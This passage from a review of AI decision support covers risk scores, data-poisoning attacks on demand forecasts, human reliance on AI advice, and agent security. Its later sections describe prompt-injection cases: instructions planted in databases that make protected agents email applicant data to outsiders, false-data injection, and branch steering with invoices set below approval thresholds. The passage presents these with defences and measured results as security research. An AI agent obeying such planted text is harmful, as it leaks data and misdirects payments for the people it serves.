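TRUST-ESD gave up about 2% of raw utility but ranked first on the headline measure, risk-adjusted utility, which is utility minus ρ times the risk score, where ρ is the weight given to risk. TRUST-ESD chooses actions partly for their low risk scores, so this measure is bound to favour it.

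The published figures also appear to use different values of ρ for different methods. If the average risk in the table is the same risk score, then ρ is (0.836 − 0.704) / 0.284 = 0.46 for the utility-only rule, but (0.818 − 0.815) / 0.162 = 0.02 for TRUST-ESD. With 0.46 for both, TRUST-ESD still scores higher, but by about 0.04 instead of the published 0.11. With 0.02 for both, the utility-only rule scores higher, at 0.830 to 0.815. TRUST-ESD scores higher only if ρ is above about 0.15, so the ranking depends on how much a firm dislikes risk.

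The lower CVaR is better evidence, because the researchers say they calculated downside risk from observed sales. Even so, no shop placed any of these orders. The data record what customers bought under the shops' real decisions, not how many more would have bought during a promotion that never took place or how many left because a shelf was empty. The compliance figure is less impressive than it looks, because a system that discards rule-breaking actions will break fewer rules. The remaining 3.3% presumably broke soft rules, which a high enough benefit can outweigh.

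A firm that wanted to use the method would have to set its own weights, because the researchers chose theirs by performance on validation data but did not publish them. The system also draws its simulated losses only from inside the conformal interval. In the tests, 6.1% of outcomes fell outside that interval, and the simulation leaves out any losses among them, although CVaR is supposed to capture such losses.

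Qiu and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker.

### A falsified forecast

A simple stock order shows what an attacker could do. The shop sells yoghurt for £10 a tub, pays £6, and spends £1 on storing each tub left over, which it then throws away. There is no extra penalty for running out. If it orders q tubs and customers want d, its profit is:

10 × min(q, d) − 6q − 1 × max(q − d, 0)

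True demand is 100 tubs. TRUST-ESD's "conservative" action is to order 5% more than the forecast. With an accurate forecast, that means ordering 105 tubs, for a profit of 1,000 − 630 − 5 = £365. If someone falsifies the sales data so that the forecast rises to 120, the same rule means ordering 126 tubs, and the profit falls to 1,000 − 756 − 26 = £218.

The interval moves from 85–115 to 105–135 but keeps its width of 30, so the uncertainty penalty stays the same and gives no sign of the falsification. The true demand of 100 now lies outside the interval, but the shop can't know this until the week is over. The predicted profit has risen from £365 to £438, so the falsified order looks better than the order based on the honest forecast. Later, the memory would record that this order earned £220 less than predicted, and similar orders would get a higher risk score. That might limit repeated fraud,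 but it would also raise the risk score of orders based on honest forecasts for the same product.

An attacker can also avoid tools that watch for unusual data. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) simulates an attack in which falsified sales figures reduced a supermarket's best order from 136 units to 116 without triggering its forecast monitor. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the supermarket's model, which most outsiders would lack.

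The damage is not always large. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated factories that shift production to hours when electricity is expected to be cheap. When the attacker could make only small changes that a person would struggle to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their financial advantage over steady production. The direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. The same is true of the yoghurt, where a forecast that is 20 too high costs the shop £147 and one that is 20 too low costs £29, a difference that the width of an interval does not measure.

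Researchers have tried to extend conformal guarantees to manipulated inputs. An attacker can make the prediction sets miss the true answer or, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes, make them too large to be useful. In a bank, the second attack would send loan officers too many referrals. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) shows how to calculate how far coverage can fall when changes to the input stay within a set size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. It also reports that training a model on attacked examples makes its prediction sets smaller, whereas *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work that found larger ones. Such guarantees offer little protection to a shop whose supplier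 can falsify sales figures by any amount.

### Rules built for the worst case

Another reply is to expect some falsification and choose an action that still does tolerably well. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, use a max-min rule. For each action, they find the lowest benefit it could bring if a chosen input were wrong by up to ε, then select the action whose lowest benefit is highest. They prove that this guaranteed benefit can never exceed what the best action would bring if the input were accurate, and that a larger ε can never raise the guaranteed benefit.

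*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a cautious decision maker who wants a result she can count on with high probability does best by using prediction sets, which conformal methods produce, and then applying a max-min rule.

In the yoghurt example, the worst plausible outcome is always the lowest demand, because running out carries no extra penalty. Under the max-min rule, the shop therefore orders the amount at the bottom of the interval. The table shows the shop's profit under four rules, with order sizes in brackets. True demand is 100 in every case.

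| Ordering rule | Honest forecast of 100 | Falsified to 120 | Falsified to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above the forecast | £365 (105) | £218 (126) | £336 (84) |
| Top of the interval | £295 (115) | £155 (135) | £380 (95) |
| Max-min over the interval (±15) | £340 (85) | £365 (105) | £260 (65) |
| Max-min with a wider range (±50) | £200 (50) | £280 (70) | £120 (30) |

The second row is TRUST-ESD's "risk-control" action. It protects the shop against empty shelves but does worst of all when the forecast is too high. Max-min over the interval costs £25 when the forecast is unaltered and saves £147 when someone has raised it to 120. If unaltered forecasts were always exact, this would pay off only if more than about one forecast in seven was raised this way. An attacker who knew the rule could lower the forecast instead, perhaps on behalf of a rival shop, and the rule would then increase the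 loss. Max-min with the wider range earns less than max-min over the interval in every column.

Harikumar and colleagues applied their rule to choosing which further data to collect before making a decision. Using artificial data with three possible actions, they compared their method with five others on 5,000 altered cases. Theirs did best on average, in the worst case and in the worst tenth of cases. On unaltered cases, a method that made no allowance for tampering was slightly more accurate than theirs. On real data about follow-up visits for osteoarthritis patients, their method matched or beat the others at moderate values of ε but got worse when ε was very large.

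None of this was business data, and the "adversary" was mainly a mathematical device for finding the worst case. The method also requires someone to specify in advance which input may be wrong and by how much. For example, a shop that protects itself only against false sales figures is still vulnerable if an attacker changes the delivery dates.

Some evidence comes from a real business. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) used records from Dingdong Maicai, a large Chinese online grocer, to plan a week of stock orders for 500 test cases. They chose each order to guard against the worst demand within a conformal set around the forecast. At 90% coverage, the best version cost 7.74% less than ordering on the forecast alone and 20.37% less than a method that built its sets from similar past cases.

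The researchers kept only products with fairly stable sales and multiplied actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4. This raised demand by 10% on average, which may have favoured rules that keep spare stock. The results show that allowing for ordinary uncertainty can save at least as much as it costs, but they do not show how the method would perform against an attacker. Its sets are centred on the forecast, so a false forecast would shift them too.

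### One number or several

A single index is useful because a firm can rank thousands of orders by it and set one threshold for referral. To calculate it, the firm also has to decide how much expected profit it will give up to avoid a given risk. Without that decision, each manager makes their own trade-off, and an auditor can't tell whether the firm treated similar cases alike.

The disadvantage is that two decisions can have the same score for different reasons. One order may score 0.6 because nobody knows how well a new product will sell, and another because it exceeds a spending guideline. The first needs more data and the second needs someone's approval, but the index doesn't show this difference. Zwart similarly argues for judging a rule by several rates, including how often it acts, refers and errs, instead of by coverage alone.

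Adding everything up also helps an attacker, because a false benefit can outweigh a genuine warning. Hard rules do not have this weakness. For example, the shop could require a manager to confirm any order based on a forecast more than 15% above recent average sales. If those sales averaged about 100 and the attacker had not changed the sales records, this rule would catch the falsified forecast of 120. It would miss one of 110, and it would delay some orders when demand really was rising.

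A sensible compromise is to use the index for sorting and show its parts to the person who decides. TRUST-ESD can already break its score into benefit, uncertainty, risk and compliance. Qiu and colleagues left feedback from real users to future work, so it is not known whether managers who see those four figures would order better than those who see only the total.

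## The view that the person and the system must be judged together

Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, object that tests and scores don't show what a person will do with the system's advice. A loan officer who makes the final decision may ignore an accurate model, which then adds nothing, or reject an inaccurate model's mistakes, which then do little harm. These researchers therefore test the person and the system together to see whether the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

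### Counting good and bad reliance

Most experiments have two steps. A participant decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. The informative cases are those in which the first decision and the advice differ, because a person who already agrees with the system gives no sign of how much she relies on it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three measures for these disagreements:

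- The switch rate is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that she adopts.
- Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that she does not adopt.

Suppose a loan officer and the system disagree on 50 applications. The system is right in 35 of them and wrong in 15. The officer switches in 28 of the 35 and in 9 of the 15. Then:

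- switch rate = (28 + 9) / 50 = 74%
- under-reliance = (35 − 28) / 35 = 20%
- over-reliance = 9 / 15 = 60%

Her final decision is right in 28 + 6 = 34 cases. Alone, she would have been right in only 15, so the advice helped her a great deal. But she would have been right in 35 if she had always followed the system, so choosing when to follow it made her results slightly worse. A colleague who switched in all 35 cases where the system was right and in only 2 where it was wrong would have the same switch rate of 74%, yet would be right in 48 cases.

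The over-reliance figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 15 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes for the officer to catch, so the bank needs more applications to measure how well she catches them.

Srinivasan and Thomason add under-reliance and over-reliance to get total inappropriate reliance, which would be 80% here. They acknowledge that a firm may care more about one error than the other. A wrong approval costs the bakery's bank eight times as much as a wrong refusal, so the bank should at least count mistaken switches to "approve" separately from mistaken switches to "refuse".

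Not everyone counts this way. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 papers they reviewed. Ten papers included all final decisions, so a mistake that the officer and the system both made from the start counts as over-reliance. With five such mistakes in the example, over-reliance would rise to (9 + 5) / (15 + 5) = 70%. Another ten papers left those cases out because the agreement may be a coincidence. The remaining two measured how far the technology dominates its user, for better or worse. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

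A bank would also have to change its routine to get these figures. Officers often see the recommendation together with the file, so the bank cannot compare their decisions before and after seeing it. The bank could ask them to note a provisional decision on a sample of applications before they see the recommendation. It could also test them on old files with known outcomes, where some deliberately wrong recommendations could be included without harming any applicant. But these files would cover only applicants the bank had accepted.

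### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

It is much easier to ask officers how much they trust the system. But Raees and Papangelis explain that the answers can mislead, because a questionnaire records a general impression, while reliance consists of decisions about individual cases. People can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

The measured link between trust and reliance is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice. The scores thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

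Trust and behaviour can also respond differently when a system changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people used a colour-identification aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their stated trust did not differ between the groups. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for invented facts and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this reliance partly to social barriers that discourage students from turning to human experts.

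Questionnaires are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when researchers altered how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review adds that a score alone cannot establish good judgement. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that behaviour is a poor measure of an attitude, so a bank that finds its officers ignoring a good system will have to ask them why.

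### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant could reduce bad reliance by responding to its user's level of trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems, and after each one learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. University graduates answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patients. The AI was simulated, with answers drawn at random so that it was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Without the AI's help, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

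Trust predicted behaviour on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. The researchers grouped all decisions made at the same trust level before calculating these correlations. This hides most of the differences between people, so the correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.425 above.

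They then varied the advice with the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons the answer might be wrong. The table shows the results for disagreements at those moments, compared with a group whose advice never changed. The ranges cover the three settings.

| Addition | Targeted error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
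|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

The gains were smaller across all disagreements. Timing mattered too, since doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time became less accurate. Making users wait ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance. A false ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help users whose trust was low.

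In a final test, 60 people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was low or high, the adjusted advice raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Over-reliance at high trust, meaning the share of wrong answers that users accepted after first disagreeing with them, fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

A bank would find this hard to copy. The assistant has to know how much the user trusts it, and the researchers' five methods of inferring this from earlier interactions worked poorly, with the best reaching a correlation of 0.51 with the trust users reported. The bank would therefore have to ask its officers how much they trust the assistant after every file, and it could not tell them the right answer straight away. The study also used small groups of 20 or 30 people, and nobody tampered with the cases or the explanations.

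Using trust as the trigger has another problem. An officer may trust the system highly because it is better than she is, and giving her reasons to doubt it could then lead her to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future versions compare the user's trust with the system's actual performance.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

An officer who uses advice well may still do worse than the system would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If officers' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

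People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
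| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice on it, while people who are bad at the task overrule the system when they should follow it. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems the researchers examined.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found neither an overall gain nor an overall loss among its experiments from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who carried out that analysis, have since covered 420 papers on newer, generative AI systems, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) again found that combinations of people and AI beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35). The shortfall was calculated from the 54 experiments that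 also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so some errors may remain.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments are partly to blame. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). They did better when participants had both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so something else may explain the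 difference.

If feedback is the reason, shop managers should learn much faster when to overrule a stock order than loan officers learn when to overrule a lending recommendation.

Another option is to divide the work between the person and the AI. Combinations that did so performed better in the 2026 analysis, though this too is only a correlation. For the bakery, software could compare the accounts with the bank statements while the officer visits the shop and asks why sales dip in August.

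These results suggest that if a bank's model is already more accurate than its officers on ordinary applications, letting them overrule any recommendation will lower accuracy on average. The bank may still want to let them do so. The law may require it, and an officer who slightly lowers accuracy on honest applications could make up for that by stopping forged ones, if she notices them.

### Crowdworkers, professionals and managers

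Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they examined used laypeople or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and that 7 used a simulated AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, the graduates earned a dollar plus ten cents for each correct final decision. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advisers, argues that experiments with crowdworkers often miss what real decision makers know and how their institutions work.

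A loan officer with a monthly lending target and a queue of files might be too quick to accept the system's approvals, and a bad loan may come to light only after she has changed jobs. If her manager asks why she overruled the system, fear of blame could make her follow it whatever it recommends. None of these experiments put managers under targets and deadlines, so the size of such effects is unknown.

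Professionals can behave very differently from the officer in the example. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 139 times, an under-reliance rate of 90%. In the 569 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched 82 times, an over-reliance rate of 14%. The net gain was 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions, or about one percentage point. Warnings against trusting the AI too much would have helped this group little, because they rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

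Studies also show that judges often overrule algorithms, with mixed results. According to *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), earlier research found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and that hiring managers often overruled recommendations because of personal bias. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a minority of judges who did better than the algorithm. A model given extra facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, predicted these judges' decisions more accurately, so they may have been using relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A bank could similarly check which officers' overrulings turn out well and what those officers knew.

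### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Much of this research aims at calibrated trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines this as trust and reliance that match what a system can do in the conditions its users encounter. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this aim suits only "small-world" decisions, in which the options and their possible consequences are known. In a "large-world" decision, people may not know their options or even what they want.

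In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was justified in trusting the tool about the distance, but might have done better to wait or turn back. Measuring reliance on the recommendation would not reveal that these other choices might have been better.

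Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust assumes a right answer against which to judge the advice, a stable standard for judging it, and a fixed set of goals and options. The standard can shift if the system changes what its user wants. They also point out that accepting advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way to deal with uncertainty. Others include following a rule and proceeding in small steps. They want AI tools to help people choose among such strategies and work out their goals and options, as well as recommend a choice.

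Defenders of calibrated trust can reply that many business decisions are close to small worlds. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, the basic choice is to lend or refuse, and the bank eventually sees which borrowers repay. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful for such decisions. When results come late, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that executives may need to check assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime. The alternative is also hard to apply, because someone has to judge the process apart from its result. Benk and Sokol admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, a reaction that reflects the bias Baron and Hershey measured.

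The defenders are probably right about routine loans, but a loan can stop being routine. The bakery's owner might be better off leasing her ovens, or borrowing half the money now and half after Christmas. A system that offers only "approve" and "refuse" will not present these options, and an officer with perfectly calibrated trust in it may not think of them either. Before showing officers the recommendation on a larger or unusual loan, the bank could ask them to write down which alternatives they have considered.

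## The view that the whole data path must be secured

A loan officer whose trust in an AI system is perfectly calibrated can still approve a bad loan if the figures on her form are wrong. Security engineers therefore look at the whole route that data takes from the source document to the final action. They argue that a system can answer correctly and still lead to a wrong decision if it was given the wrong question or false facts, so a firm should check at every handover between components that the meaning of the data has not changed.

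Data handovers can fail without an attacker. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) simulated compliance checks on 23,000 credit cases in seven Latin American jurisdictions. In 3,582 of them, data providers failed to supply evidence needed for the decision, so the case should have gone to a person. A system that ignored missing evidence still decided about 1,970 of these cases (55.1%). Adding a checking and recovery layer reduced that to about 230 (6.5%). A test that used only complete files would not have revealed this fault.

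### How a correct answer becomes a wrong approval

In *DICE*, Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a credential that no longer permits an operator to use a machine. Suppose it expired on Monday and she asks to use the machine on Thursday. The right decision is to refuse, but a fault at any of three handovers can produce an approval even though Jev answers correctly:

- **Extraction:** The software records the expiry date as Friday, so Jev finds the credential valid on Thursday.
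- **Question:** The software asks whether it should *withhold* permission, and the next program treats Jev's yes as an approval.
- **Interpretation:** The software attaches last week's genuine approval to Thursday's request.

To test extraction, the researchers chose six invented requests that the system should have refused and tried up to five altered dates on each. The system eventually approved all six. Reversing the question produced wrong approvals in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers did not count the twelfth because Jev itself answered incorrectly. Reusing an old answer produced wrong approvals in all 12 cases.

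They then applied all three changes to another 36 cases with six kinds of rule, and every decision came out wrong. This shows that the faults do not depend on one form of rule, but it is weak evidence of how often an alteration would work elsewhere, because the researchers had built the cases so that the changes could reverse the decision.

### Which checks worked

The table shows how many wrong approvals got past each check, and how many valid cases the check accepted.

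| Handover | What the check asks | Wrong approvals that passed | Valid cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Do the facts match the source document? | 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Question | Does the question express the policy? | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Question | Does "yes" mean "approve"? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Interpretation | Did this answer really come from Jev? | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
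| Interpretation | Does this answer belong to the current request? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Two of these checks did not help. The reversed question still listed every condition in the policy, so it passed the comparison of meaning. The old approval had come from Jev, so it passed the authenticity test.

The source check stopped all six wrong approvals but also rejected 3 of 36 valid cases, or 8.3%. At that rate, a bank with 1,000 valid applications a month would have to review about 83 of them again, which would take about 21 hours at 15 minutes each. Dong and colleagues advise treating a rejection as a reason to review the file or extract the facts again, not as a refusal. The 8.3% is rough because the 36 cases included reworded and renewed versions of the same 12 records. The perfect score for accepting valid questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers redesigned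 that test after finding a defect in it.

In these studies, the attacker controls one component but cannot reach the source document, the policy, the final decision rule or the log of Jev's answers. A real intruder might alter both the extracted date and the copy of the document used to check it. There is no estimate of how common such faults are, but the check on "yes" is so simple that a bank could justify it even if the fault were rare. To justify the source check, which takes staff time, the bank would need to know how often its own extraction goes wrong.

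### Knowing where data came from

The source check is useful only if the source is genuine. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since.

Software can carry provenance as a label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email. It labels each item as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and when it combines two items a and b, the result takes the less trusted label:

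label(a combined with b) = label(a) ⊔ label(b), where T ⊔ U = U

For the bakery, the bank might trust a list of debts it fetched from a credit agency, but not an income figure from a statement the owner uploaded. The debt-to-income ratio is then untrusted too. The bank could set a rule that no loan above £10,000 goes ahead automatically on untrusted income, and ask the owner's own bank for the figure instead.

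*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) requires the label to come from the authenticated channel that delivered the data, not from a judgement about the content. Otherwise, anyone who can imitate a bank statement can obtain the label "from the bank".

Knowing where data came from does not establish that it is true. For example, a statement that comes directly from the owner's bank may show £5,000 that her cousin lent her for a week to make her balance look healthier.

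### Binding an answer to its request

Software can avoid reusing old answers by storing each answer with the facts, question and record version that produced it, and comparing these with the current case before acting. If someone has added a tax bill to the bakery's file since the approval, the versions differ and the software has to ask the question again.

This is an exact comparison, so no model has to interpret anything. That may be why it rejected no valid case in the study by Dong and colleagues. A bank would still have to decide which changes should cancel an approval, or a corrected telephone number could cancel one.

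The same information also matters when a decision is audited afterwards. An automated auditor given only the old request and its answer accepted all 12 wrong approvals, while one given the whole history, including the later change to the record, accepted none. The researchers had corrected this second audit after finding a fault in its first version.

### Limiting what each component can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access that its task requires. A model that reads the bakery owner's letters does not need permission to pay out money. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this matters even when a firm screens incoming text, because some hostile text will get through, and the damage then depends on what the misled model is allowed to do.

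*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system for enforcing such limits with an earlier one called Progent. It tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. No attack succeeded against either system. While under attack, the agents completed 59% to 60% of the banking tasks and 87% to 89% of the tasks involving email, calendars and files. The newer system's figures assume that a person approves some of the blocked actions, so a firm would also have to pay for that person's time.

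Least privilege can't remove access that the task requires. A component that pays suppliers needs permission to make payments, and fraud with a false invoice requires no other permission.

### Separating instructions from data

A language model normally receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates them by using two models. The first reads the user's request but no outside documents, and writes a short program setting out every step. The second extracts values from the documents but cannot take any action. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against the firm's rules before taking it.

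Suppose the bakery owner's supporting letter contains a line telling the system to email her file to an outside address. The second model may follow this instruction, but it has no access to email, and the program contains no step that sends the file anywhere. Unlike filters and detectors, this protection does not depend on recognising the line as an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the design as well suited to firms that cannot retrain the models they use, because the controls lie outside the model.

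*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo with little loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested five models on 112 professional tasks that require several agents to cooperate. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to write its program before any data arrives, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. The researchers had to add these descriptions.

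Costa and colleagues also found that protection greatly reduced the share of tasks completed when they tested FIDES, which combines its labels with a similar separation. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Unprotected | FIDES with rules |
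|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages and web pages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from the model's limited skill, and a stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. But FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks by design. Those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as making a payment, and FIDES is meant to stop outside text from triggering payments.

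A lending process may lose less performance than these general assistants did. The bank knows the steps in advance: extract the income, fetch the debts, estimate the risk, and send the result to an officer. Nothing in the applicant's documents should change that order, so the bank can write one fixed program and have its own staff check it. However, none of these papers measured the performance loss in lending, and unusual applications might not fit a fixed program.

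### When protected agents pass on an attack

Protecting every component separately does not necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three AI agents that had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Each agent was protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, wrote a summary, and included it in a message to a notification agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and it survived in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it sent the summary to the colleague but also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

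The researchers solved this by giving each message two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The software blocks any instruction that includes material from a tool, such as the database. The researchers then ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it separately, and none succeeded with the two-part messages. On the professional tasks, the two-part messages lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

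The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so on this test a firm using it would have accepted the drawbacks of separation for no measured gain. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in other researchers' tests, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. The case for separation therefore depends on how persistent the firm expects its attackers to be.

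*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilt CaMeL's approach on a formal mathematical basis and found further gaps in CaMeL's defences. It also found that some kinds of task required softer protection.

### A false invoice that contains no instruction

Suppose a supplier delivers flour worth £3,900 to the bakery but sends an invoice for £4,800. The invoice contains no hidden command. The second model correctly extracts the amount, the program pays it, and the bakery loses £900, even though CaMeL has worked as designed.

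*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) expects that separating instructions from data will not be enough on its own. False data can also determine which part of a fixed program runs, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. If the program pays invoices under £5,000 and refers larger ones to a manager, a supplier can avoid the manager by falsely writing £4,800, without adding any step to the program. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes limiting the damage by having the model examine each untrusted item separately, so that an instruction planted in one cannot affect how the model reads another. The model can still return a wrong value for the item that contains the instruction.

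In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 against a related attack that plants false data disguised as trusted data, such as an email that appears to come from a known colleague. Without added defences, 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that planted instructions. The table shows how three defences performed.

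| Defence | Successful false-data attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes that mark genuine data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent's limits on actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

With CaMeL's separation alone, 25.0% of the attacks still succeeded because the second model extracted false values and the program used them. Adding CaMeL's normal data tracking lowered that rate only to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that removed the labels during extraction, which is itself a failed handover. The strict version also treats a step as untrusted if untrusted data determined whether it ran. It stopped every attack but completed barely a third of its tasks, a rate few firms would accept.

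Strict tracking would not solve the flour problem either. The inflated invoice does come from the supplier, so its label is correct. An honest invoice from the same supplier would carry the same label, so a rule based on the label could not block the inflated invoice without also blocking the honest one.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out four conditions for a secure agent. It acts only on its user's instructions, sends data only where the rules allow, uses tools that do only what they claim, and makes judgements that irrelevant material cannot influence. They give CaMeL full marks for the first two and none for the others. They define the condition on judgement as:

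J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is the resulting decision, and δ is any addition that does not change the right answer. For example, a sentence in the loan application that calls the bakery the best in the county should not affect the decision. Qu and colleagues know of no technique that guarantees this, because the agent has to read the document to judge it.

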